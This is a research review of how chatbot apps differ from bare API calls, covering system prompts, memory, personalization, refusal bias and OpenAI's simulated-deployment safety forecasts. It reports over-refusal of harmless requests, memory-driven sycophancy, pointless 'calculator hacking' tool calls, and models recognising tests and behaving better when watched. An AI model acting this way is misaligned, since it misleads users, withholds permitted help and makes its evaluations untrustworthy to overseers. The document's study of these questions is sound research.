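The effect also varied by system. The average size of the gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.5 for Gemini and from 5.0 to 3.9 for GPT 5.4. It rose from 3.1 to 3.4 for Sonnet, from 2.6 to 4.0 for Opus and from 3.9 to 7.1 for GPT 5.3, where the HellaSwag breakdown accounts for most of the increase. The prompt barely reduced the largest gap on an ability test, which was GPT 5.4's on WinoGrande. GPT 5.4 scored 94.0% through the bare API, 92.6% with the prompt and 75.0% in the app.

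Prompts worked somewhat better when the original gap was larger. In the 14 combinations with an original gap of at least 4 points, the average gap fell from 8.8 points to 7.0. In the other 31 it rose from 1.6 to 2.9, because when two scores nearly match, a prompt that changes one of them usually widens the gap. Part of the improvement in the first group is probably a statistical artefact, since selecting the largest gaps tends to include those that chance had made larger.

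The closer match in consistency does not show that the prompted API was behaving like the app. Two systems can be equally inconsistent while getting different questions wrong, and a prompt that simply confuses a model will also lower its agreement. If the prompted GPT 5.3 had a 63% chance of being right on every HellaSwag question, its agreement would have been 0.63² + 0.37², or about 53%, compared with 96% through the bare API. That alone would have lowered the average over all 45 combinations by about 1 point, half of the fall that Wang and colleagues measured. This is an extreme case, since some questions are surely easier than others.

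### Temperature and reasoning

Wang and colleagues also varied temperature and top-*p*, which callers can set through the API. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on HellaSwag and the bias test BBQ. They tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 and top-*p* values of 0.9 and 0.95, changing one setting at a time with reasoning switched off, and ran each version three times. The best and worst settings differed by 0.9 points on average and never by more than 1.6, and none of the eight comparisons was significant.

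Multiple-choice tests, however, are poorly suited to detecting effects of temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the right letter a probability of 95% and one wrong letter 5%. At a temperature of 0.5, the right letter's probability rises to 99.7%. The model already chose it nearly always, so the score hardly changes. A long reply to someone in distress involves hundreds of such choices, many between options with much closer probabilities, and each choice affects what comes next. The results are therefore good evidence that temperature doesn't explain the gaps on BBQ and HellaSwag, but weak evidence about its effect in open conversation.

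The reasoning settings had slightly more effect. Only one of the eight comparisons was significant, with GPT 5.4's accuracy on HellaSwag rising from 92.1% at low effort to 94.4% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a larger difference of 4.2 points on the same test, but its repeated runs also varied a lot and the difference was not significant.

Switching reasoning on or off mattered more than choosing between levels, as Haiku's results show.

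| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBQ (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API, reasoning off, various sampling settings | 87.7–88.7 | 91.6–92.3 |
| API, reasoning on, three budgets | 91.6–92.3 | 87.5–88.9 |
| App | 84.0 | 89.2 |

With reasoning on, Haiku came close to its app score on HellaSwag but moved further from its app score on BBQ. A researcher who tested only HellaSwag might have decided that the app used reasoning, and then applied that setting to BBQ, where it made the mismatch worse. None of the settings reproduced the app's scores on both tests.

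The sweeps left out AITA and WinoGrande, which had the largest gaps. A separate comparison of model versions provides a little of the missing data: GPT 5.4 with reasoning off scored 82.0% on AITA, compared with 84.8% in the main API runs and 75.6% in the app. Turning reasoning off therefore closed less than a third of the AITA gap, just as it had explained less than half of the fall on WinoGrande.

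In that comparison, GPT 5.4 with reasoning off got 81.7% on HellaSwag, but it got between 85.5% and 87.1% in the sampling sweep, where the settings look almost the same. Wang and colleagues don't explain this difference of about 4 or 5 points, which is larger than any effect of temperature in the sweep.

They also never combined a prompt with a change of settings, and the combination could matter. An instruction to keep replies short probably hurts a model that works through a problem in its visible answer more than it hurts one that has already done so in hidden reasoning. Combining the five prompts with just three reasoning levels and two temperatures would make 30 versions, each needing repeated runs on nine tests. This is affordable through the API, but a search over many versions can find one that matches the app by luck. Researchers would need to choose the best version on some of the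 questions and check it on others.

### What Claude's published prompts changed

Anthropic's published prompts offer a better-documented test than circulated copies. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used them to study a failure that can arise when developers train a raw text predictor to be an assistant. The training uses many separate collections of examples, such as coding problems, refusals or polite corrections, and a model can learn accidental patterns from a collection along with the intended lesson. It might learn, for instance, that formal vocabulary means the user wants computer code.

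Their simplest example is arithmetic. Asked through the API whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Its answers depended heavily on the wording. When Murray and colleagues asked about a similar sum in many ways, 20 times each, Haiku said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "2+5=7?".

To find more cases, they built an automated search called SURF. It picks up to five prompt features at random, such as "asks for a yes or no answer", and has a language model write a prompt with those features. It sends the prompt to the model under test, and another model scores the reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. The search then favours the features from the worst failures and repeats, usually with 360 new prompts per round.

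Without a system prompt, 52% of the 75 final results for Haiku 4.5 in the search for unjustified contradictions were real failures, compared with 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the search for refusals of harmless requests, the figures were 100% for Haiku and Sonnet and 1% for Opus. The searches deliberately look for failures, so these percentages measure how well the searches worked, not how often ordinary users run into the problems.

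Murray and colleagues then repeated the search with Anthropic's published prompts in front of every question. The failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce but did not disappear. The paper shows the sizes of the reductions only in a chart. The result suggests that a bare API call can exaggerate some of a model's odder faults, especially in reply to short questions with nothing before them. Murray and colleagues did not run the same questions in the Claude app, so the test doesn't show how closely the prompted API matched what users get.

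The prompt's instructions may not explain all of its effect. Murray and colleagues ran a related experiment with Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. It had learned to reject true statements about inventions, and would deny, for example, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding earlier conversation turns before the question reduced these false rejections. This held for every kind of turn they tried, including unrelated examples and examples in which the assistant rejected a claim. Text before the question seemed to help regardless of its content, perhaps because the training examples that caused the fault had nothing before them.

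If a score changes when researchers add an app prompt to an API call, the cause could be the company's instructions or simply the several thousand words of added text. Researchers could separate the two by testing a third version with an irrelevant text of the same length, such as a washing machine manual. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues report this control for the app prompts.

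Two other experiments with Tülu 3 suggest how a prompt might break a benchmark, as GPT 5.3's prompt did on HellaSwag. In the first, Murray and colleagues rewrote maths questions in LaTeX, a typesetting format, without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then tried to use a Python mathematics package 50% more often. It had no access to the package, so it made up the output, and its accuracy fell. In the second, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of one of Tülu 3's training collections, with headings such as "Context:". Its answers became about 70% shorter, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B hardly changed.

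An app prompt contains many formatting instructions and may describe tools that the API call doesn't supply. GPT 5.3 might have responded to these features instead of the question, much as Tülu 3 did. Nobody has tested this explanation. If the audit used its usual scoring rule, replies without a clear answer weren't scored, so the model must mostly have given the wrong letter rather than an irrelevant paragraph.

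### Copies, position and tools

A failed rebuild does not show that the app's system prompt has little effect. The copy of the prompt could have been incomplete or out of date, which is why Wang and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of approximate prompts. Their method section gives no date for the copies, and companies could have revised their prompts during the almost three months covered by the app data. The app may also have used a different checkpoint, in which case even a perfect copy of the prompt would have been tested on the wrong model.

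An instruction's position can matter as well as its wording. *Position is Power* (2025), by Anna Neumann, Elisabeth Kirsten, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and Jatinder Singh, treats system prompts as a source of bias in language models. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that system prompts can change a model's bias compared with user prompts. Someone rebuilding an app therefore has to put the app's text in the right place. A line such as "I'm a nurse, be direct with me" could go in the system prompt or the user's message, and outsiders don't know exactly how each app passes custom instructions to its model.

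An outsider may be unable to give ChatGPT's instructions the same rank in an API call that they have in the app. OpenAI's instructions outrank a developer's, and someone who copies them into an API call is acting as a developer. The model may therefore give the copied text less weight than the original. This should matter most when the instructions conflict with what the user asks for. Tests such as WinoGrande involve little conflict, so rank is an unlikely explanation for GPT 5.4's lower score in the app.

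Tools are a larger gap in the evidence. Wang and colleagues kept tools out of the app runs as far as they could, so they had none to add back to the API. This made the comparison cleaner, but many people use the apps with web search on. Rebuilding that setting would require the same tool descriptions, the same rules about when to search and the same search engine. Even OpenAI's own search may behave differently in the app and the API, since ChatGPT cited different news sites to German users on the web than it did through the API.

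A useful experiment would separate the effect of a tool's description from the effect of what the tool finds. The researcher would send the same questions in four versions:

- without any tools
- with a description of the search tool, but with an instruction not to use it
- with a working search tool that the model may use when it chooses
- with the search results already pasted into the message.

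Any change in score between the first two would be due to the extra text alone. A difference between the last two would show the effect of leaving the decision to the model. The question about the cancelled holiday needs no search, so any change in its score would most likely come from the description. A question about an airline's refund rules would probably depend far more on the search results. A study of ordinary app use needs both kinds of question, because an average over only one kind would misrepresent what tools do.

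### Better judgment or a greater readiness to refuse

Some effects of a system prompt are easy to misread even when the prompt is copied exactly. A prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests either by helping it tell them from harmless ones or by making it more likely to refuse any request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception and memory.

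The method starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

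The first measure, *d′* (discriminability), is how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, *c* (the response criterion), is lower when the model refuses more readily. A model that refused 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones would have a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 short system prompts with eight aims, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each aim had three levels of detail, with three wordings per level. They tested 13 models and measured refusals by ten of them on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests.

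The prompts changed *c* much more than *d′*. Average *c* was 0.553 under prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 under those that emphasised refusing, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured effect sizes with partial eta-squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the variation linked to one factor with the variation left unexplained. Whether the prompt emphasised answering or refusing had an effect size of 0.286 for *c* and 0.080 for *d′*. More detailed instructions also made the models more willing to refuse (0.188) but did not significantly change *d′*. The choice of model mattered far more than any prompt, with an effect size of 0.914 for *d′*.

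The study's averages illustrate this. The two formulas rearrange to *z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −*d′*/2 − *c*. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, close to the study's average, these give the first two rows below. The third row is an invented prompt that does improve the model's judgment.

| Prompt | *d′* | *c* | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
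| Emphasises answering | 2.4 | 0.553 | 74% | 4% |
| Emphasises refusing | 2.4 | 0.302 | 82% | 7% |
| Improves judgment (invented) | 2.9 | 0.553 | 82% | 2% |

The last two prompts would score the same on a test with only harmful requests. But on 100 harmless requests, one would produce about seven refusals and the other about two. A comparison of the bare API with the app therefore needs harmless requests too, to show whether the app is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more often.

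The study's system prompts only loosely resemble those in apps. They were a few sentences long and each had a single aim, while a company's prompt may run to thousands of words and ask for warmth, caution and brevity together. Gupta and Tanwisuth also ran calls without a system prompt but left them out of the main statistical tests, so those tests compare one kind of prompt with another. The refusal analysis used only 28 to 30 requests for each of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its figures for individual current models are rough.

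A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the replies without seeing the requests, and a human who checked 105 of them chose the same label for 69%. They agreed on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 replies that limited their help and offered a safe alternative. These disagreements are a bigger problem for the study's finer categories than for *d′* and *c*, which depend only on whether a reply is a refusal.

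Those categories do show that prompts shift a model's behaviour without fully controlling it. Replies that asked the user for clarification rose from 32% under other prompts to 47% under prompts that called for clarification. Refusals rose from 16% to 21% under prompts that emphasised refusing, so most replies to a "refuse first" prompt were still not refusals, which is appropriate when the request is harmless. A line in a published app prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the model does what the line asks.

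### Reading companies' own tests

Anthropic can run a better version of this experiment than any outsider because it has the real prompt and knows which checkpoint it is testing. It reported in its system card that the claude.ai system prompt helped Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests. The next question is whether the model also refused more harmless requests. If it did, then in signal detection terms, part of the improvement would be a stricter threshold rather than better judgment.

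The evidence from earlier Claude models is mildly reassuring. Murray and colleagues searched for failures, including refusals of harmless requests, and found that the published prompts generally made failures rarer. A prompt that only increased caution would be expected to cause more unnecessary refusals. But they searched for unusual failures in older models, while the system card covers Opus 5, so neither result replaces a test of both kinds of request on the same model.

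The two measures could also clear up the audit's sycophancy result, where a lower score in the app might mean worse judgment or just a gentler manner. For AITA, a hit would be clearing a poster whom the Reddit forum had cleared, and a false alarm would be clearing the poster in the flipped version, who is at fault. Here a lower *c* means that the model is readier to clear people. With invented figures:

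| Route | Clears posters in the right | Clears posters at fault | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| App | 95% | 33% | 2.1 | −0.6 |

In this example, the app judges the quarrels as well as the API does but gives everyone more benefit of the doubt. The woman who called her sister selfish would be more likely to hear that she did nothing wrong, whether or not that was true. A company could address this by changing the tone its prompt asks for. If *d′* had fallen instead, the model would have become worse at telling who was at fault, and a change of tone might not fix it. Wang and colleagues scored the replies to the original posts separately as well as in pairs, so it should be possible to do this calculation with their data.

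### Where app prompts should matter most

App prompts are especially likely to change the results of tests that measure behaviour the prompts address directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores assistants on how well they support a user's ability to shape their own future. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. The benchmark uses 3,000 simulated user messages. Each reply starts with 10 points, and a language model deducts points for specified faults.

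In the learning tests, a student asks for guidance without the answer. A reply loses 4 points if it asks no guiding questions and another 4 if it leaves out the necessary background. In its prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic asks for short answers with no more than one question, which could easily lower the score here. But the prompt's section on users' wellbeing might raise the score on social boundaries, where an assistant loses points for agreeing to act as someone's partner without mentioning the risk of emotional dependence. The same prompt could raise one score and lower another, and the overall average might hardly change.

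Sturgeon and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the multiple-choice tests that make up most of the rebuilding experiments. They first tried a multiple-choice format but switched to free replies because the options models picked did not match how they behaved when replying freely. A researcher could therefore match an app's scores on BBQ and HellaSwag and still have a poor copy of how the app talks to people.

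Researchers could use a small sample from the app to check the prompted API on each behaviour separately, since a good match on correcting misinformation doesn't mean it will match on relationships. Wang and colleagues found that the same copied prompt reproduced Gemini's WinoGrande score almost exactly but missed its AITA score by 11 points.

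## Real users' accounts, memory and conversation logs

A copied system prompt is the same for everyone, but an account used for years also gives the model text about its owner. The benchmark audit excluded this text by using new accounts with memory switched off. To learn whether the audit's results hold for established users, researchers need real people's accounts, or at least their conversations.

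### Thirteen questions in 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared answers from the API with answers from people's own accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in, pasted 13 questions into their chatbot, each in a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. They also put the questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API at a temperature of 1.

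Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, haircuts, restaurants and credit cards. Two others came from the medical part of MMLU, and two from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgment. One of the ETHICS questions was whether it was acceptable for a teacher to skip a spelling test because the pupils had played soccer at recess.

Answers varied much more between accounts than between API calls. Asked which companies the user might like, the API named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In people's accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. One of the study's three measures of variety was entropy,

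*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is an option's share of all the recommendations in a set of 100 replies. If all 100 replies list the same five companies, each has a share of 20% and *H* = ln 5, or 1.61. If no company appears twice, there are 500 of them and *H* = ln 500, or 6.21. The accounts scored higher than the API on all three measures for all nine questions.

On one MMLU question, the accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that the API never gave. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked benchmark questions on which the API already varied. They also checked a sample of 50 links to participants' chats. Of the 32 usable chats, one contained substantively wrong content. At that rate, 400 participants would paste in about a dozen faulty answers, enough to put a few on every option.

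The study can't show how much of the variety came from memory, because API calls lack everything the app adds and the study didn't also test new, empty accounts in the same apps. A system prompt shared by all users would probably change their answers in similar ways, so location, past chats and custom instructions are better explanations for why users' lists differ. The survey also told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions first, so some accounts may have been more personalised than usual. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Some of the others were reluctant to log in or create an account, and they may use chatbots differently.

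### Real users and simulated ones

In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues analysed what appears to be the same fieldwork, from April and May 2025, for differences by race and gender. They wrote down 22 hypotheses in advance, and most of the differences they tested were not statistically significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods also differed by gender. ChatGPT recommended a dating app aimed at queer people to 14 of its 77 queer users, but the same model never did so through the API.

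These small differences are a problem for the common API method of telling the model who is asking. When Wang, Beeghly and colleagues added "Keep in mind that I am" and an identity to the request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White users. It recommended *Little Women* to all women and no men. In the real ChatGPT accounts, *Black Panther* came up for one of 400 people, 200 of whom were Black. An auditor who used only the API would have reported extreme stereotyping that hardly any user saw.

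Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried three subtler ways of simulating a user. Before the question, they put a random stranger's conversation, a stranger's conversation on a related subject, or an invented profile such as "I'm retired. I have eight grandchildren." The profiles tended to produce the most variety, overshooting even the real accounts, much as some of the copied system prompts did.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also gave ten simulated users 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied more across these users than across ten repeated API runs, by an amount comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For Gemini, every simulated user's score was below every API score. They conclude that personalization could completely reorder a leaderboard. That is possible, but the test did not use real accounts, and rankings would change only if the added text affected some models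 more than others.

On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user with a chat history an answer that had not appeared in ten API runs. Some of these differences are due to chance. If a model gives a certain answer 5% of the time, that answer has a 24% probability of being missing from one set of ten runs and appearing in the next, even without any chat history. A second set of ten API runs would show how much of the 23% is due to something other than chance.

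### How memory reaches the model

For the woman who called her sister selfish, custom instructions and memory might reach the model like this:

1. She fills in a form of custom instructions. In 2025, ChatGPT's form asked what users did, which traits ChatGPT should have and what else it should know about them. Her entry is "I'm a nurse, be direct with me".
2. During ordinary chats, software picks out facts that seem worth keeping and saves them as short notes, perhaps "Often argues with her sister about money".
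3. When she asks about the cancelled holiday, the software looks for relevant notes or passages from old chats.
4. It places what it finds before her question, possibly with an instruction to personalise the reply. The model then processes everything as one text.
5. The new chat may produce more notes, so a mistake in one note can affect many later replies.

For step 3, software often turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. If *a* and *b* are the embeddings of the question and a note, their similarity is

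(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is close to 1 when the two texts are about similar things. The search returns the closest notes even if none of them is useful, unless the software sets a minimum.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests three memory systems that follow this pattern, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The researchers submit a chat history, wait for the system to extract its notes, then retrieve some and insert them as a bulleted list before the question. Consumer apps may work differently. According to ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in 2025 to let it refer to past conversations, and in 2026 Google introduced tools that connect Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube.

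Users can see only part of this. In the fieldwork by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know that the list of saved notes existed, including 55% of those who had notes in it. Asking the chatbot was often unreliable. Of 251 people who said they had told ChatGPT their name, 39% were told it did not know it. Of the 149 who said they had not, 36 got a name anyway, and 15 of those names were wrong. One participant said that none of ChatGPT's saved notes about them were true.

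### Does memory make a chatbot more agreeable?

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot website built by the researchers, asking whatever they would normally ask a chatbot and sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then tested five models on ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's history.

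The ten conflicts came from the same Reddit forum as the benchmark audit's AITA test, and each ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" The forum had decided that the poster was wrong in every case. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the poster was wrong. GPT-4o scored the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history (%) | Change with the student's own chats (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
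| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | not significant |

The changes are regression estimates for a reference user, so adding them to the first column gives only approximate results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the result is about 75%, up from 30%.

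A model wrote the memory profiles by summarising the same chats. For three of the five models, the summary had a much larger effect than the full conversations, although it can't have contained more information about the student. The likely reason is that the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the user's information. Sending the instruction with an empty profile would help test this.

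The researchers also ran a control that the experiments with app prompts lacked, by putting unrelated conversations of the same length before the question. This raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, compared with 4, 12 and 25 for the students' own chats. So part of what looks like flattery of a familiar user may be a reaction to any long text before the question. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because that model sometimes produced gibberish and the researchers dropped 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the students' own.

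Every poster was at fault, so the study can't separate worse judgment from a greater readiness to clear everyone.

In a second test, students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. A history made no significant difference on average, but the match improved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale where the model had correctly inferred the student's politics.

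These are real histories, but the students weren't using an app. The website sent their messages to GPT 4.1 Mini through the API. Companies don't make their apps' memory available through the API, so Jain and colleagues had to build a simple substitute. Two weeks is also a short history. Fang et al. (2026) analysed 48,495 conversations from 82 American adults, an average of nearly 600 each.

Studies with generated data mostly point the same way. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that user profiles and retrieved memories lowered 13 models' scores on sycophantic bias by 61.7% on average. *OP-Bench* (2026) offers a mechanism, reporting that memory systems retrieved notes even when none was relevant, models paid too much attention to them, and replies became more approving. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgment and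 debate in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Judging by the title, the results are more mixed, and personalization doesn't seem to make models give in to users in every role.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to real people. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) point out in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that most tests of personalization have relied on synthetic data. They collected 550 human conversations to study the gap.

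*RealCompanion* (2026) tested models on long-running real conversations. The models recalled the user's state about as often as they would by guessing among four options, and no memory setup fixed this. An app with memory could therefore be more flattering without being better informed about the user.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Some used a version with memory, some a version that drew on an intake survey, and some a version without personalization. Several of the changes in how people interacted with the chatbot came mainly from repeated use. Without a control group that used an unpersonalized version, a before-and-after study would make these changes look like effects of memory.

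There is much less direct evidence on safety. No published study seems to have used people's real histories to test how an app's memory changes its refusals or its replies to someone in crisis.

### Where "real" conversations come from

Researchers who can't recruit users often use public collections of chats. The largest collections come mostly from third-party websites that offered the models, so the chats are from real people but not from the companies' own apps.

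WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face Spaces, a service that hosts small web applications, in return for permission to publish the transcripts. The application passed their messages to OpenAI's models without ChatGPT's system prompt, memory or routing.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023 with 25 models, collected on Chatbot Arena and the demonstration site for an open chatbot called Vicuna. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor sends one message to two unnamed models and votes for the better reply. The site runs open models itself and reaches commercial ones through their APIs, so a vote between Claude and GPT compares their API replies.

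Conversations that people share by link from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini come from the apps, as did the chats on ShareGPT, an early site where people published their ChatGPT conversations. The apps produced these replies with all their hidden layers in place, including the system prompt and any memory, but a shared page normally shows only the messages. People also tend to share chats that are funny, impressive or alarming, so a shared link is good evidence that an app gave a certain reply but poor evidence of how often it does.

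| Collection | Where people were typing | What it shows about an app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat | a third-party page connected to OpenAI's models | what people ask, but not how ChatGPT answers |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | the Vicuna site and Chatbot Arena | what people ask, but not how the apps answer |
| Chatbot Arena votes | a site that compares two models | which API replies people prefer |
| Shared links | the company's own app | that a reply occurred, but not how often |
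| Volunteers' own accounts | the company's own app | how answers to set questions vary between users |

The questions in WildChat may not be typical of what people ask in the apps either. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the conversations in its sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People may also be less willing to describe a family quarrel on a site that publishes transcripts.

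### OpenAI's tests on its own traffic

The companies have the data that outsiders lack. OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, for example, analysed over 1.5 million chats, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) later used OpenAI's logs to test how models behave.

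OpenAI's method starts with recent ChatGPT conversations from which software has removed identifying details. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write a new reply. Another model checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The rate of each kind serves as a forecast, which OpenAI can compare with the actual rate after release. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

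The simulation's forecasts were useful but rough. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the software after the model's release.

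The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a pointless web search as if it were using a calculator. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2.

To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own conversations. Because the model and the earlier messages were the same as in ChatGPT, any remaining difference had to come from the surroundings, such as tools that behaved differently in the simulation. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the surroundings, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

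This is probably the best evidence on how hard it is to rebuild an app, because OpenAI had the right checkpoint, real conversations and its own software, and still couldn't fully reproduce ChatGPT. But the errors were largest for behaviour that depends on tools, so plain conversation may be easier to copy.

OpenAI's sample, described by Williams and colleagues, excludes temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The benchmark audit used Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT and the study of delusional conversations used temporary chats, so the sample could not have included conversations from either study.

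### A public substitute

Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the simulation study, tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead of private logs to forecast how often models misbehave. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior with those in ChatGPT. The typical error was about threefold, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies, that range runs from about once in 110,000 to once in 900. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to using tools and carrying out long tasks as for the rest.

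Even so, OpenAI had an advantage over outsiders in this test because it generated the replies with the same safety systems it uses for ChatGPT. The test therefore showed that WildChat's questions are a fair substitute for ChatGPT's questions, but not that API replies are a fair substitute for ChatGPT's replies.

In a further test, Sheahan and Carroll did use APIs, sending 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asking GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behavior. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, their ranking matched Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs. This suggests that a cheap API test can rank models sensibly, but neither method measured the apps. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, produced nearly the same order, but it is also an OpenAI model.

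### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and many test prompts are easy to spot. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test far less often in replayed ChatGPT conversations than in traditional evaluations, and about as often as in real traffic. This is encouraging for tests built from real chats. It also suggests another reason why benchmark scores from a bare API call might not match the app, especially as Anthropic trains Claude to treat a missing system prompt as a sign of API use. But the traditional evaluations differed from the ChatGPT conversations in their questions as well as their setting, so the result doesn't show that a missing system prompt alone is enough for a model to recognise a test.

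Counting a model's mentions of being tested is an imperfect measure of its awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes a similar comparison between evaluations and real traffic and warns that a model's silence does not prove it is unaware. Mentions of testing can also have innocent causes. A reply about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in an online discussion of the OpenAI study, gave tool errors as one trigger.

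Researchers outside OpenAI have to find their own examples of ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 333 deployment transcripts, including 188 chats, and 413 evaluation transcripts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses Claude Code sessions from the UK AI Security Institute's own staff. Both choices are sensible, but coding sessions at a government institute are very different from conversations in a consumer app.

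### What outsiders can check

OpenAI reports only aggregate rates from its logs and has good reason not to release the conversations. Some of the ChatGPT users in the study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues agreed to share their saved notes, which included detailed health histories and information about illicit drug use, friends and children. The researchers did not publish the notes, or the chatbots' full replies to most questions, because the replies often repeated personal details. In an earlier draft, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues note that users were twice as likely to share this data when paid 40 cents, so consent alone may not be much protection.

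So nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its graders labelled the replies correctly, whether the sample was representative or whether the company missed a kind of misbehavior it wasn't looking for. OpenAI published some unflattering results, including the 21-fold error and the failure to beat a no-change forecast, which makes the rest more credible. The stakes are fairly high because the team has said in a post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that its findings have already informed release decisions.

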